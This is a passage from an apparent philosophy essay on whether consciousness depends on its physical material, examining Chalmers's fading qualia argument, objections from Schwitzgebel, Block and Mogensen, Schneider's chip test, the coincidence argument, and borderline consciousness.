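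But Joe could be rational and still be wrong. A rational person follows her evidence, and if all her evidence is misleading in the same way, she will reach a false conclusion and have no reason to give it up. The blind patient could correct his mistake by reasoning better, but Joe is already reasoning well. Chalmers therefore also needs to show that a rational person's evidence about her own experience can't be systematically misleading.

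### Is the replacement itself a pathology?

Block denies that Joe is healthy in the relevant sense. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, quotes him as calling Joe's pathology "one of the conditions that makes introspection unreliable", where *introspection* is the process by which people learn about their own present experience. Block also observes that familiar cases provide "no precedent for such massive unreliability", which is to be expected because none of them involves a person with chips in place of half his brain.

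Chalmers describes Joe as free of any *functional* pathology. This standard makes Joe healthy by definition, since every chip does the work of the neuron it replaced. But doctors also identify diseases by the state of the tissue, and a small tumor is a disease before it affects anything the patient does. A critic can say that judging Joe's health by function alone begs the question. She thinks that neurons support experience as well as pass on signals, while Joe's chips only pass on signals.

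Chalmers could reply that the critic assumes the point at issue too, since calling Joe ill because his chips don't support experience assumes that they don't. However, Chalmers's own argument starts from that assumption to derive something absurd from it, so the critic is entitled to use it as well. If silicon doesn't support experience, the surgeon has removed much of what Joe's judgements are about but left in place everything that produces those judgements.

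Chalmers needs a reason to think that only a change of function could make introspection unreliable. One reason is that every known illness that gives people false beliefs changes how their brains work. But an illness that took away experience and changed nothing else would have no symptoms, so doctors would never have found it.

### The audience objection

Schwitzgebel has argued at length that introspection is unreliable even in ordinary people, but his objection to the fading argument doesn't depend on this. Nor does he reject its conclusion, for which he has his own Copernican argument. His complaint is that the argument shouldn't persuade the people it is meant for:

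1. The argument is meant for someone who doubts whether Robot, the fully silicon system, is conscious.
2. Robot says that it sees vivid red, just as the original person does. The doubter must therefore think that such reports may be false or empty. If she trusted them, she wouldn't need an argument.
3. A system with a single neuron left is almost the same as Robot, so she should doubt its reports as well.
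4. Further back in the series is a system, say with 75 percent of its neurons replaced, about which she would say that if Robot has no experience, this one has none either. She should doubt its reports for the same reason.
5. A system with 70 percent replaced might have some faint experience. But it gives the same reports in nearly the same way, so it is unclear why she should trust it.
6. The fading argument requires her to trust it, because Chalmers rules out fading on the ground that such a system couldn't be so wrong.

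The percentages are only for illustration. The doubter trusts the unaltered person's reports and distrusts Robot's. She could extend her trust forward through the series or her distrust backward, and Chalmers gives her no reason to prefer either.

Claiming that introspection is infallible wouldn't help Chalmers. If Robot has no experience and introspection is never wrong, then Robot isn't introspecting, only producing the words that an introspecting person would produce. The doubter would then have to ask whether Joe is introspecting or partly doing what Robot does.

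### A cartoon of introspection

Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe would go wrong. He imagines an introspection module, which he places for convenience in the pineal gland, a small structure deep in the brain. To find out whether the person is experiencing red, the module sends a query to the visual areas at the back of the brain and bases its judgement on the answer. If $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the signals it receives from the rest of the brain, its judgement is some function of them:

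$$j = g(s_1, \dots, s_k).$$

Suppose a surgeon replaces the visual areas with silicon but leaves the module's neurons in place, and suppose silicon doesn't support experience. The chips send the module exactly the signals that the neurons they replaced would have sent. None of the $s_i$ changes, so $j$ doesn't change either, and the person sincerely judges that he is seeing bright red.

Schwitzgebel admits that this account is simplified and that introspection is probably much less tidy. But a more realistic account would lead to the same result, because if introspection involves many brain areas that check one another's outputs, the chips will preserve the signals among them.

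This should change how improbable an unnoticed fading seems. The person in the worked example earlier gave it 0.05, along with 0.02 for a sudden loss and 0.13 for indeterminate cases, and ended up with a probability of about 0.71 for independence. If the story about the module persuades her to raise the 0.05 to 0.20, the total for dependence is 0.35, and the probability of independence becomes

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.35} \approx 0.59.$$

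If she raises it to 0.35, the total is 0.5 and the argument has no effect on her at all.

Schwitzgebel makes the same objection to the dancing qualia argument. Suppose the switch replaces the part of the brain responsible for the experience of red with a silicon version that produces some other experience. The module receives the same signals before and after, so the subject notices nothing. Schwitzgebel compares this with a viewer looking at a green tree fifty feet away in good light. If someone replaces the tree with a red one and adds a device that turns its light green before it reaches the viewer, he will think he is still looking at a green tree, but nobody would conclude from this that his eyesight is poor in normal conditions.

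Chalmers might object that people don't observe their experiences from a distance, as they observe trees. Perhaps an experience is red just because the module represents it as red. Schwitzgebel answers that the surgeon would then have to replace the module itself to make the experience dance. The new module would represent everything as the old one did, so the subject would have no concept or memory with which to register the change. He compares this with blinking and then seeing a slightly different maroon. But a person misses the change in maroon because it is too small for her color concepts, whereas she does have concepts for telling red from blue. Schwitzgebel acknowledges this difference but thinks the explanation is similar. The tree is the better comparison, since it shows how a good method can fail to detect even a very large change.

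### How Chalmers can answer

The doubter distrusts Robot's reports because Robot may have no experience at all. Chalmers can reply with his own remark that, in Robot's case, there is in a sense nobody there to be wrong. His generalization is only about conscious beings, so she can apply it to Joe without applying it to Robot. She doesn't need to know where in the series consciousness ends, because the argument requires only that, if experience fades, some system in the series is conscious and badly wrong about its experience.

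This answers the objection as the numbered steps present it, because the doubter now has a reason to treat a faintly conscious system differently from its unconscious neighbor, but it doesn't answer the point about the module. If Robot is possible, the whole process that leads to the words "I see bright red" can run without any experience, and the same process runs in Joe. His faint experience could make him more accurate only by affecting his judgements, which by stipulation are the same as they would have been with vivid experience or none. So the doubter has no reason to expect Joe to be right just because he has some experience.

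Chalmers could then ask why such a process is ever accurate, even in ordinary people. This question leads to a separate argument about coincidence that doesn't depend on trusting Joe.

Schwitzgebel concludes, a little too strongly, that the fading argument should not persuade its intended audience. Someone may be fairly sure that conscious beings know roughly what they are feeling, and only mildly inclined to doubt that Robot is conscious. When she notices that these opinions conflict, she may reasonably give up her doubt about Robot. Schwitzgebel's explanation of Joe's error gives her a reason to give up the first opinion instead, but how much it persuades her depends on how sure she was to begin with.

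He concedes that it would be more elegant if the original person, Joe and Robot were all conscious and all correct about their experience. But the doubter already suspects that nature is inelegant in this respect. And if she has already counted simplicity in favor of substrate independence, she can't count it again here.

### Trying it: the chip test

Perhaps someone could settle the matter by having the operation. In 2019, the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed such a procedure, called the chip test. Doctors suppress one small part of a patient's brain and have a chip do its work, while the patient introspects to check whether she has lost any experience. If she notices a loss, she reports it and the procedure stops. Otherwise, the doctors move on to the next part. The chips pass if they replace the whole brain and the patient never detects a loss.

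Schneider worries that people might want silicon brains because such brains would be durable and easy to back up, but that if silicon can't support experience, the operation would be a kind of suicide that friends and family mistook for a success. She gives two reasons to take this seriously. The chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter a great deal for life, so they might matter for consciousness too. And much of the brain's most sophisticated work, such as turning a pattern of light into a scene with solid objects, happens without consciousness, so perhaps chips could do all of the brain's work without it.

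She means a pass to count as good evidence that the chips support experience, but she doesn't treat a single failure as evidence that silicon can't support it, since the engineers may have wired something badly. Only a long record of failures would count against the material. She also admits that engineers could build sham chips to deceive the rest of the brain, though she thinks this would be difficult and unlikely.

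Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the test has the same audience problem as the fading argument. Schneider wants a test because she doesn't trust a fully silicon person's claim to be still conscious. But the test relies on what the same person said when her brain was almost entirely silicon. Schneider expects any loss of consciousness to appear in small steps that a person could notice, but Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that gradual change can make mistakes easier to make.

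They illustrate this with thirst. A chip replaces a region that normally hosts the experience of thirst, and when the introspection module queries the chip, it gives the answer that the region would have given. The person carefully considers how she feels and reports that she is still thirsty. This would happen even if the engineers had no intention of building a sham, because any chip that accurately reproduces the region's responses would lead to the same report.

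The problem remains on a very different theory of introspection. On what Udell and Schwitzgebel call containment views, among which they count some of Chalmers's later work, a proper introspective judgement contains the experience itself, as in "I'm having *this*". Such a judgement can't be wrong in the usual way, because it includes the experience it is about. But if a chip supplies the signals without the experience, the person may not be making such a judgement, and her words would sound the same either way.

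A containment view also makes Joe's case harder to describe. When he attends to his faded experience and thinks "I'm having *this*", his thought is about tepid pink, and it is true. He is mistaken when he classifies the experience as bright red or claims that it contains dozens of shades. So someone who thinks people can't be wrong about experiences they are directly aware of can still accept that Joe misdescribes his.

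Udell and Schwitzgebel think the test could still help check a brain's internal organization. A replacement brain might produce the right behavior while working quite differently, for example by passing signals mostly forward and rarely back. Outsiders might not detect this, but it could become apparent if each chip had to work with the remaining neurons. People who think consciousness depends on such details would learn something if the subject passed the test.

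### Why the result is known in advance

Chalmers already knows what he would report in his switching experiment. The result of Schneider's test is less certain, because she doesn't think silicon chips will match neurons at the finest scale. At best, they might match the functions of larger parts of the brain. So a subject might well report that half her visual field had gone blank. But she could report this only if the chips had affected the rest of her brain differently from the neurons they replaced. She would then have shown that her experience changed when her brain's organization changed, which both sides expect.

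If the chips reproduce the neurons' function perfectly, the subject will report no loss of consciousness whether or not one has occurred, so her report isn't evidence either way. If the chips are imperfect, a report of loss may result from their imperfection rather than their material. The test can therefore be informative only when it doesn't isolate the effect of the material.

### Would the subject know something that others don't?

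Chalmers predicts that his switching experiment would leave him more convinced that organization determines experience, and perhaps he would be justified. He might have the experience itself as evidence, while outsiders would have only his reports. If a surgeon had replaced all his neurons with silicon and he still had a vivid experience of red, then silicon could support experience, and he could hardly have better evidence for it.

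The subject would judge his experience to be vivid whether or not silicon supports experience, so this judgement has a likelihood ratio of 1 for him as well as for everyone else. Actually having vivid experience would be decisive evidence, but he has that evidence only if silicon does support experience.

If the patient is still conscious after the replacement, he is like a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. He couldn't have observed the alternative, because if silicon didn't support experience he wouldn't be conscious to observe anything. It is still reasonable for him to be impressed that he is conscious. Unlike the prisoner's survival, though, the patient's consciousness isn't visible to spectators.

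The objection that a system without experience would reason in the same words and with the same confidence applies equally to people who have never had surgery. A functional isomorph of the reader that had no experience would insist just as firmly that it was conscious, and few people think this should make the reader doubt that she is conscious.

The patient has an additional reason for caution, because he knows he has had an operation that, on a hypothesis that serious people hold, would make him overconfident about his experience. Similarly, a man who learns that a device may be turning red light green should trust his eyes less. This gives the patient a strong reason to doubt his judgments about how vivid his experience is or how many distinctions it contains, but a weaker reason to doubt that he has any experience, since a being who consciously wonders whether he is conscious must be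 conscious.

The subject's private evidence is therefore better at the end of the series than in the middle. After a complete replacement, if he is conscious at all, he can be confident that silicon supports some experience. Halfway through, he could be like Joe, who has some experience but is wrong about how much. This is awkward for the chip test, which relies on the checks in the middle. A single complete replacement would give a conscious survivor the same evidence as the end of the gradual series.

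The patient couldn't share this evidence with anyone, though. An innocent defendant knows she didn't commit the crime, but the jury hears the same denial a guilty woman would give. A perfect lie detector would help the defendant but not the patient, because a patient whose experience had faded would still sincerely deny it. If a woman considering the operation interviewed a thousand earlier patients and they all said they felt well, she would learn that the chips worked, but she would be no closer to knowing whether any of the patients was conscious.

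## The coincidence between experience and what people say about it

Joe calls the uniforms bright red because of a process that also runs in ordinary people, and in them it seems to give the right answer. Someone who thinks silicon can't support experience has to explain why it does, since on her view the process could run without any experience at all. This gives defenders of substrate independence an argument that doesn't require trusting Joe:

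1. The functional organization of a person's brain produces everything she says and judges about her experience.
2. If substrate dependence is true, a change of material could remove her experience and leave that organization as it was.
3. She would then make the same judgements with or without the experience.
4. So if her judgements are right, that is luck.
5. Her judgements are right, and it isn't luck.
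6. So substrate dependence is false.

Step 5 relies on the familiar idea that reports which are consistently correct are probably not correct by luck. If a prisoner in a windowless cell announced the weather correctly every morning, his guards would suspect that he could see outside, perhaps through a crack in the wall, before they believed he was guessing.

### From zombies to chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, used this idea in *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle* (2008) to argue against *zombies*, imaginary beings that match people atom for atom but have no consciousness. He points out that when someone attends to her own awareness, she thinks the words "I am aware of being aware", and she may then say them aloud or type them. Her awareness seems to be one cause of the typing. But if a zombie could type the same sentence for the same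 physical reasons, her awareness would not be a cause of her typing it.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument is weaker against an unconscious silicon isomorph than against a zombie. A zombie's talk about experience has the same physical causes as a person's, while an isomorph's has different causes inside each chip. Perhaps something in the chemistry of neurons causes people to talk about experience, and something else causes the isomorph to talk in the same way. Yudkowsky finds it incredible that removing some overlooked property of the synapses would destroy the original cause of the talk and also install a new cause with identical effects. But in the replacement case this is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because the surgeon chose chips that have those effects.

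Block describes two computers that perform the same computations, one with electricity and the other with fluid in pipes. The fluid helps cause what the hydraulic computer does, even though the electrical one performs the same computations without it. Similarly, the material of a neuron can help cause a judgement even if another material could have caused the same one. So step 1 doesn't imply that the material has no causal role, because the organization is just the pattern of what the material does.

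### How much luck is left?

Chalmers (2018) discusses the coincidence at length in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*. The "meta-problem" is to explain why people think consciousness is so hard to explain. Since what people say about consciousness is behavior, he expects scientists to find brain mechanisms that account for it. But if those mechanisms would produce the same statements without consciousness, it is strange that the statements are true. Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that, on this view, Chalmers's own papers "just happen to be perfectly right, by a separate and additional miracle".

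One way to avoid the miracle is to deny that what people say about their experience is true. This is the approach of *illusionism*, the view that introspection misrepresents what goes on in people and that the felt qualities they seem to find are partly or wholly an illusion. Defenders of substrate independence instead accept people's judgements as accurate and tie experience to organization. Since either view avoids the miracle, the coincidence alone doesn't establish substrate independence. Chalmers rejects the strongest form of illusionism, which implies that nobody ever feels pain, because he thinks it obvious that people do.

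Both positions make it hard to treat a brain and a detailed simulation of it differently. If the simulation preserves everything introspection responds to, the two form the same beliefs about their experience for the same reasons, and it would be surprising if only the biological brain's beliefs were true. An illusionist can say that both sets of beliefs are false in the same way. On that view, people have no qualia to begin with, so replacing someone's neurons couldn't take them away.

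Opponents of independence do better to attack step 4. Chalmers observes that a complete account of someone's brain could explain her belief that there is a table in front of her without mentioning tables, and that the same brain activity could occur without a table. Her belief isn't lucky if a table caused it. Likewise, a person's judgements about her experience aren't lucky if her experience causes them. Chalmers uses the term *realizationism* for the view that consciousness itself carries out the relevant processes, and notes that someone who thinks consciousness is essentially biological can hold it.

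He also replies that an experience is part of what makes up a belief about it, so a being without the experience couldn't have the same belief. But he admits that this doesn't remove the coincidence, since one can restate it in terms of dispositions to speak and judge, which an isomorph would share.

Chalmers thinks that even on realizationism, it can seem lucky that consciousness carries out these processes when something else might have. He says the same about laws that link brain processes to experience, since they could have been different. His own principle of organizational invariance faces this difficulty too, because he regards it as a law of nature that could have failed, and people would still have made the same judgements if it had. The functional law and the tissue law therefore both leave the match between judgement and experience unexplained, and differ only in whether that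 match extends to silicon.

Experiments on why people talk about consciousness may not help decide between these views. In *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, White argues that every main position on consciousness can explain such talk, and that nobody can tell which explanation is correct without already taking a position.

### If experience simply is a biological state

Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, denies that the match between experience and what people say about it has to involve luck. Suppose experiences are identical to certain carbon-based brain states. Silicon isomorphs then have no experiences, only what Pautz calls "ersatz-experiences", although they say everything that people say. On this view, the fact that experience accompanies people's judgements is just the fact that carbon-based states produce those judgements, which is unremarkable. Isomorphs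 also judge correctly, since their judgements are about their ersatz-experiences.

Pautz thinks supporters of the identity should say that the carbon-based states are no better than the silicon ones, whether in value or as a source of knowledge. On this view, a patient whose neurons were replaced would lose her experiences but receive something just as good. This is a good answer to the argument, but it makes substrate dependence much less alarming. People who fear that the operation would extinguish the patient's inner life can't give this answer, because they think the two kinds of state differ enormously.

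According to Pautz, a serious problem of coincidence requires three assumptions: experiences are distinct from all physical and functional states, they by their nature give people reasons (as pain gives someone a reason to want it to stop), and physical events have only physical causes. Given these assumptions, it is remarkable that the laws linking brain states to experiences pair each brain state with an experience that makes sense of the behavior the state causes. The state that makes people spit out rotten meat comes with a nasty taste, and the one that makes them eat more oranges comes with a pleasant taste. Under other laws, people would eagerly eat oranges that tasted of rotten flesh and call them delicious. Or every brain state might come with the same lukewarm sensation all over the body, and people would still discuss paintings just as they do now.

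Pautz calls this match *normative harmony*. A dualist has to assume that it holds in every isomorph if they accept the functional law, or in every living brain if they accept the tissue law. So the problem is mainly an objection to dualism, whichever of the two laws one prefers.

### A claim about fine-tuning

In *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia* (Brownstein, 2025), Adam Brownstein tries to turn the coincidence into an argument from physics. He works mainly with the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. He imagines removing the qualia from a world like ours, in which people talk about them, while leaving every particle on its path. He argues that the particles' starting positions would then have to be *fine-tuned*, or arranged with extraordinary precision, to lead to that talk without qualia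 to prompt it.

He compares this to a billiards player who pockets every ball with a single stroke. The cue ball's initial position and speed look ordinary, but a slightly different stroke would have spoiled the result. He predicts that if someone randomly nudged the particles at the start of the zombie world and let events unfold again, the zombies would no longer talk about qualia.

The nudge would probably change the zombies' exact words eventually. It would also change the date of every storm, but there would still be storms, because storms don't depend on a precise starting arrangement. Whether zombies would still talk about qualia depends on whether brains organized like ours generally produce such talk. Brownstein assumes they don't, while Chalmers expects scientists to discover how brains produce it.

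Brownstein also imagines a surgeon replacing the part of a man's brain responsible for seeing color with an ordinary computer circuit, which is supposed to do the same work without supporting experience. When asked which of two objects is green, the man chooses correctly. Brownstein thinks the man would be relying on a hunch and would know it, so he would behave differently from someone who saw the color. This contradicts the assumption that the circuit would leave his behavior unchanged, and Brownstein concludes that qualia affect what people do.

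The contradiction arises only if we already assume that qualia have effects beyond those of the brain's signals. Without that assumption, if the circuit sends the rest of the brain the signals that the neurons would have sent, we should expect the man to judge that he sees green, just as Joe judges that he sees bright red. He wouldn't judge that he is following a hunch.

In Brownstein's theory, qualia influence which of several physically possible courses events take. He suggests that physicists may therefore have to change the Born rule, which they use to calculate the probabilities of quantum measurement outcomes. He supports this with philosophical arguments rather than measurements that contradict the rule. He also concludes that present-day computers aren't conscious in any way that affects what they do, because their results don't depend on tiny disturbances. A computer made of falling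 dominoes gives the same answer if someone turns each domino slightly, so qualia would have nothing to influence.

Brownstein's condition concerns how a system works, whatever its material, so it is not a case for substrate dependence. He allows that a computer that amplified tiny disturbances might be conscious. If he is right, the circuit in his replacement case could not do everything the neurons did, so the patient would not be a functional isomorph of the original person.

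### The turnover of molecules

Chalmers raises the possibility that molecular changes may be altering everyone's qualia right now without anyone noticing. If experience depended on such details, someone who judged that an apple had looked the same for the last minute would be right only if the details happened not to change, so the same coincidence would have to recur from moment to moment. Chalmers thinks people should take the possibility of these unnoticed changes no more seriously than the idea that the world began five minutes ago.

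The worry counts against some theories more than others, depending on which properties they tie experience to. It is a serious problem for any theory that ties experience to particular atoms or their exact arrangement, because brain cells constantly replace most of their molecules. It is also a problem for a theory that ties experience to the precise form of some protein, if harmless mutations have given people slightly different versions of it. But the tissue law requires only features such as a membrane and ion channels, which don't drift because a neuron that lost them would stop working. Natural selection can therefore keep a material constant indirectly, when animals have no other way of doing what the material does.

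A supporter of the tissue law can also rule out unnoticed changes in her experience without assuming that introspection would reveal them. She can infer that her experience is stable from the fact that her neurons are still alive, although this inference is only as reliable as her theory.

### Why the match might need no luck

The same reasoning answers much of the original argument. Every brain that has evolved on Earth has both the organization and the living tissue that the tissue law requires. So if that law is true, people's judgements about their experience are as reliable as they would be under the functional law.

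A defender of independence can ask why the law should require the same material that evolution happened to use. This repeats the question about carbon, with the same likelihood ratio of $1/q$ and the same doubt about selection effects. Someone who has already counted carbon in favor of independence can't count it again as a coincidence between experience and judgement.

The strength of this objection depends on the number of material conditions, though. Suppose each of $n$ kinds of experience, such as sights, smells and pains, had its own condition, and brains had an independent probability $q$ of meeting each one. The probability that people are right about every kind of experience would be $q^n$. If $q$ is 0.8, this is 0.8 for one condition but about 0.01 for twenty. So the coincidence is a strong objection to a theory that requires many separate facts about the material to hold, but a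 weak one to a theory that requires only living tissue.

This calculation assumes that people are right about all twenty kinds of experience, which nobody has checked independently. If the condition for smell had failed, people would have no experience of smell but would still insist that they had it.

### Copies and independent inventions

If the tissue law is true, a silicon isomorph is wrong about its experience, and we also need to explain why something that feels nothing would complain of a headache. According to Schwitzgebel and Pober's mimicry argument, it complains because engineers built it to do what a human being does. In the replacement case, Schwitzgebel (2025) writes in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, the chips would perfectly mimic whatever introspection normally uses. In another post, he notes that machines have become remarkable mimics of human writing without the kind of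 architecture likely to support much consciousness. He recommends looking at how a machine works inside and how it came to be designed.

The mimicry argument is sensible when applied to a machine trained to produce human-sounding text, but an isomorph copies far more than words. It is like a student who has learned to make a pianist's sounds the way she makes them, whereas a recording reproduces only the sounds. The isomorph has its organization because it was copied, but it then reaches its judgements by the same steps as a person. The mimicry argument therefore gives a reason not to treat the isomorph's reports as evidence of experience, but no reason to think they are false.

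If silicon creatures that had evolved on their own talked about consciousness, copying from humans could not explain it. Brownstein imagines an island of people who have been zombies from birth, and he thinks they would be extremely unlikely to invent talk about qualia. In a 1987 paper, Chalmers argued that almost any intelligent machine would say it was conscious and find this puzzling, and that a convincing theory must therefore attribute consciousness to machines. If he is right about what machines would say, silicon islanders who had our functional organization and had never met a human would write books much like ours about the mystery of consciousness.

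Someone who accepts the tissue law has to say that both populations arrived at the same puzzle by the same reasoning, without copying, and that only one of them was right. This position is consistent, but the islanders could defend a silicon law with the same arguments, and explain the accuracy of their own judgements by the fact that everyone on the island is made of silicon. She prefers her law because she is conscious, and they would give the same reason for preferring theirs. It is harder to accept that the islanders are wrong about being conscious than that a machine designed to imitate people is wrong about it.

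The comparison with the islanders requires only one person and one isomorph, not a gradual series. Surgery is a poor way to produce the isomorph, because matching each chip to a neuron already explains why the patient talks as before. The argument also avoids the audience objection, since a doubter has to assume only that she is right about her own experience, not that Joe is right about his. But she can grant that and still hold that living tissue makes her right.

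## Vague boundaries and experience as a whole

Chalmers's argument about Joe assumes that if Robot has no experience, then experience must either vanish at a single step or fade on the way to Robot. But many ordinary words have borderline cases. A man with thinning hair, for example, may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. If consciousness has such cases too, there is a third possibility, which is that partway through the series it may be neither clearly true nor clearly false that the subject has any experience at all.

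### A heap of sand

A million grains of sand, suitably piled, are a heap. Taking one grain from a heap still leaves a heap. But anyone who accepts both claims can apply the second one 999,999 times and conclude that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers call this the *sorites paradox*, after the Greek word for a heap. If $H(n)$ means that $n$ grains are a heap, the reasoning is

$$H(1{,}000{,}000), \qquad H(n) \rightarrow H(n-1) \text{ for every } n > 1, \qquad \text{so } H(1).$$

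One argument of this kind starts from the tempting premise that replacing a single neuron never ends consciousness, then applies it to every neuron in the brain in turn. Some critics think Chalmers's argument is a disguised version of this one.

Chalmers replies that only a superficial reading makes his argument a sorites. He says a sorites argument works by ignoring a continuum, whereas he accepts the continuum and objects to the middle cases because Joe would be wrong about his own experience. Mogensen agrees that the argument doesn't have the form of a sorites. Chalmers also concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that one last chip could take a subject from very faint experience to none, so he doesn't need the premise that a single chip never makes the difference.

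However, the continuum that Chalmers allows is one of brightness. Joe's red fades to tepid pink and then to something fainter, but even the faintest pink is definitely an experience, just as a very dim lamp is definitely on. Between a heap and a few scattered grains, by contrast, there are cases where it is unclear whether the word "heap" applies at all. Chalmers mentions that heaps have vague cases, but his argument doesn't allow for cases where it is vague whether someone has experience.

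### Neither clearly conscious nor clearly mistaken

Mogensen's reply applies this kind of vagueness to the replacement series. Let $E$ be the original person's exact, vivid experience of the basketball game. At the start, the subject definitely has $E$. After the surgeon has replaced a good portion of the brain, it is indeterminate whether the subject has $E$, but he definitely has no other experience. It is therefore indeterminate whether he has any experience. Later, he definitely doesn't have $E$ and still has no other experience, so he is definitely unconscious. He never has a faded experience, such as tepid pink or a distant rumble.

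This description is natural for someone who thinks that experience is a kind of brain activity. Mogensen borrows the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's finding that conscious experience in people involves "a coherent brain-scale assembly", in which widely separated groups of neurons synchronize and jointly represent a scene. (Dehaene thinks that a machine could probably do the same and be conscious.) Suppose that $E$ is one such brain-wide pattern, and that any clearly different experience is a clearly different pattern. The chips preserve the pattern of activity exactly, so no different pattern ever appears. But it becomes unclear whether a mixture of neurons and chips still counts as a brain, and so whether its activity is brain activity.

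The statue of Aristotle that slowly turns from bronze to gold illustrates this. At some point, it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal. But there is definitely no bronze of Plato there, and the statue never becomes a bronze of someone who looks a bit less like Aristotle. Mogensen thinks the original experience likewise doesn't turn into a duller one as its material changes.

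To show that this avoids a sudden loss, he needs a theory of vagueness. On many theories, a sentence about a borderline case has a *truth-value gap*, meaning it is neither true nor false. *Supervaluationism* explains such gaps by considering all the reasonable ways of making a vague word precise, called its *sharpenings*. One sharpening of "bald" might draw the line at 5,000 hairs, and another at 6,000. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and neither otherwise. Some supervaluationists add that a sentence has a higher degree of truth if it is true on more sharpenings.

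Suppose, for illustration, that we could reasonably set the minimum proportion of neurons needed for "brain activity" anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, and that we give every value in that range equal weight. If $p$ percent of the neurons remain, with $p$ between 30 and 70, the degree of truth of "the subject has $E$" is $(p-30)/40$.

| Neurons remaining | Degree of truth of "the subject has $E$" | Status |
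|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1 | true |
| 60 percent | 0.75 | neither true nor false |
| 50 percent | 0.5 | neither true nor false |
| 40 percent | 0.25 | neither true nor false |
| 20 percent | 0 | false |

For any two neighbors in the series, the sentence "this subject has $E$ and the next one doesn't" is true on at most about one sharpening in forty billion, because with $10^{11}$ neurons the range from 30 to 70 percent covers forty billion replacements. The sentence is never simply true, and in that sense experience never suddenly disappears. Experience declines gradually only in the sense that it becomes less and less true to say that the subject has it, while the experience itself doesn't get dimmer.

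Joe now looks much less strange, because there is no sharpening on which he is conscious and badly wrong about how things look to him. On every sharpening on which he is conscious, he has the original vivid experience, so he is right that the uniforms look bright red. On the others he has no experience, and Chalmers already accepts that a system without experience might claim to have some.

Joe will still insist that he is definitely conscious, which isn't true. This doesn't worry Mogensen. Chalmers supports his principle about self-knowledge with familiar cases, and none of them uncontroversially involves a being whose consciousness is indeterminate, so nobody has observed how accurate such beings usually are about their own experience.

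This reply works better for someone who identifies experience with brain activity than for someone who accepts the tissue law, on which experience is something additional that living tissue produces. "Brain activity" is an ordinary description of a complicated thing, so we can easily accept that it is vague. A vague condition such as "enough living tissue" is harder to accept in a basic law of nature. If the law specifies an exact quantity instead, there is again an exact point at which experience begins.

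### If the boundary is sharp but hidden

Under supervaluationism, the sentence "at some step a subject has $E$ and the next one doesn't" is true because every sharpening puts the boundary somewhere and so makes it true. Yet, awkwardly, there is no particular step of which this is true. Mogensen acknowledges this and offers a second reply for readers who find it suspicious.

The second reply is also for *epistemicists*, who think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, holds that there is an exact number of grains at which a pile becomes a heap. On this view, there is also a single neuron whose replacement turns a brain into something else. If experience is brain activity and nobody in the series ever has a duller experience, replacing that neuron takes the subject from vivid experience to none.

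Mogensen thinks this need not embarrass an epistemicist. She already believes that one neuron can make the difference between a brain and a non-brain, so she can accept that one neuron makes the difference between experience and its absence. The sentence about Teru's yellow socks, which gets fainter down the page while the socks it describes stay bright, is meant to show how this could happen without anything mysterious. He distinguishes a *vehicle*, such as the marks on the page, from its *content*, what the marks represent. An experience is also a vehicle with content. When someone sees a yellow triangle of cloth on a player's shirt, the experience represents something yellow and triangular without being yellow or triangular itself.

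On this reply, Joe's experience has the same content as the original person's but a degraded vehicle. If it also feels different in a way that isn't part of its content, Mogensen thinks Joe could easily miss the difference. He needs to assume only that people rarely attend to anything in their experience except what it represents, or find it difficult to do so, not that they can't.

The distinction is most convincing for vision. It is less clear that the throbbing of a headache is something the headache represents rather than just how it feels. If the vehicle of a pain could degrade in a way that made the pain less intense, Joe would be wrong about how intense his pain was, but people usually notice when a headache eases. Mogensen could reply that the degree of pain is also part of the content, as some philosophers think. Chalmers has identified the felt qualities of experience with certain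 representational properties, so he is not well placed to object.

### Can it be indeterminate whether someone is conscious?

Many philosophers think the first reply fails because consciousness can't have borderline cases. Chalmers, Searle and Colin McGinn find this intuitive, but few philosophers have argued for it in detail. Michael Antony (2008) sets out conditions for conceiving of a borderline case of anything and argues that conscious states can't meet all of them. Jonathan Simon (2017) argues that for any borderline case, there must be a description that would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. A hair count can do this for baldness, but he argues that no physical description could do it for consciousness, because one can conceive of a zombie that fits any such description. Michael Tye also now rejects borderline consciousness, though he used to accept it, as Schwitzgebel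 recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021).

Mogensen thinks these arguments face serious difficulties, and cites Hall's *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2023). He also points out that insisting that consciousness is sharp comes close to assuming that biological theories are false. Brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks consciousness is brain activity has good reason to think consciousness is vague too.

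Peter Godfrey-Smith argues from evolution that consciousness has borderline cases. Animals developed from single cells through a long series of small changes, and it is hard to believe that at one point a conscious creature had an unconscious parent almost identical to it. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, turns this into a choice between four options: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, or there are borderline cases. Some people, such as Philip Goff, find vague consciousness unacceptable and accept panpsychism, the second option, instead.

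Schwitzgebel rejects a sharp line between being conscious and not being conscious because nearly every scientific theory of consciousness ties it to something that comes in degrees. On one leading theory, for instance, a conscious state is one whose information is widely available across the brain. No theory gives a reason why a particular amount of availability is enough and slightly less isn't. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, he adds that an AI system could make information available to some of its processes but not others, which might leave it somewhere between conscious and not conscious.

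Schwitzgebel considers two ways to defend a sharp line, which closely resemble Chalmers's two options. On the first, consciousness appears all at once, as ice forms when water reaches its freezing point. He replies that many properties of water change together when it freezes, but falling asleep and waking up don't always involve such a dramatic, coordinated change. If consciousness changes enormously while everything else hardly changes, the evidence for consciousness doesn't reflect the change, and consciousness makes little difference to what anyone does.

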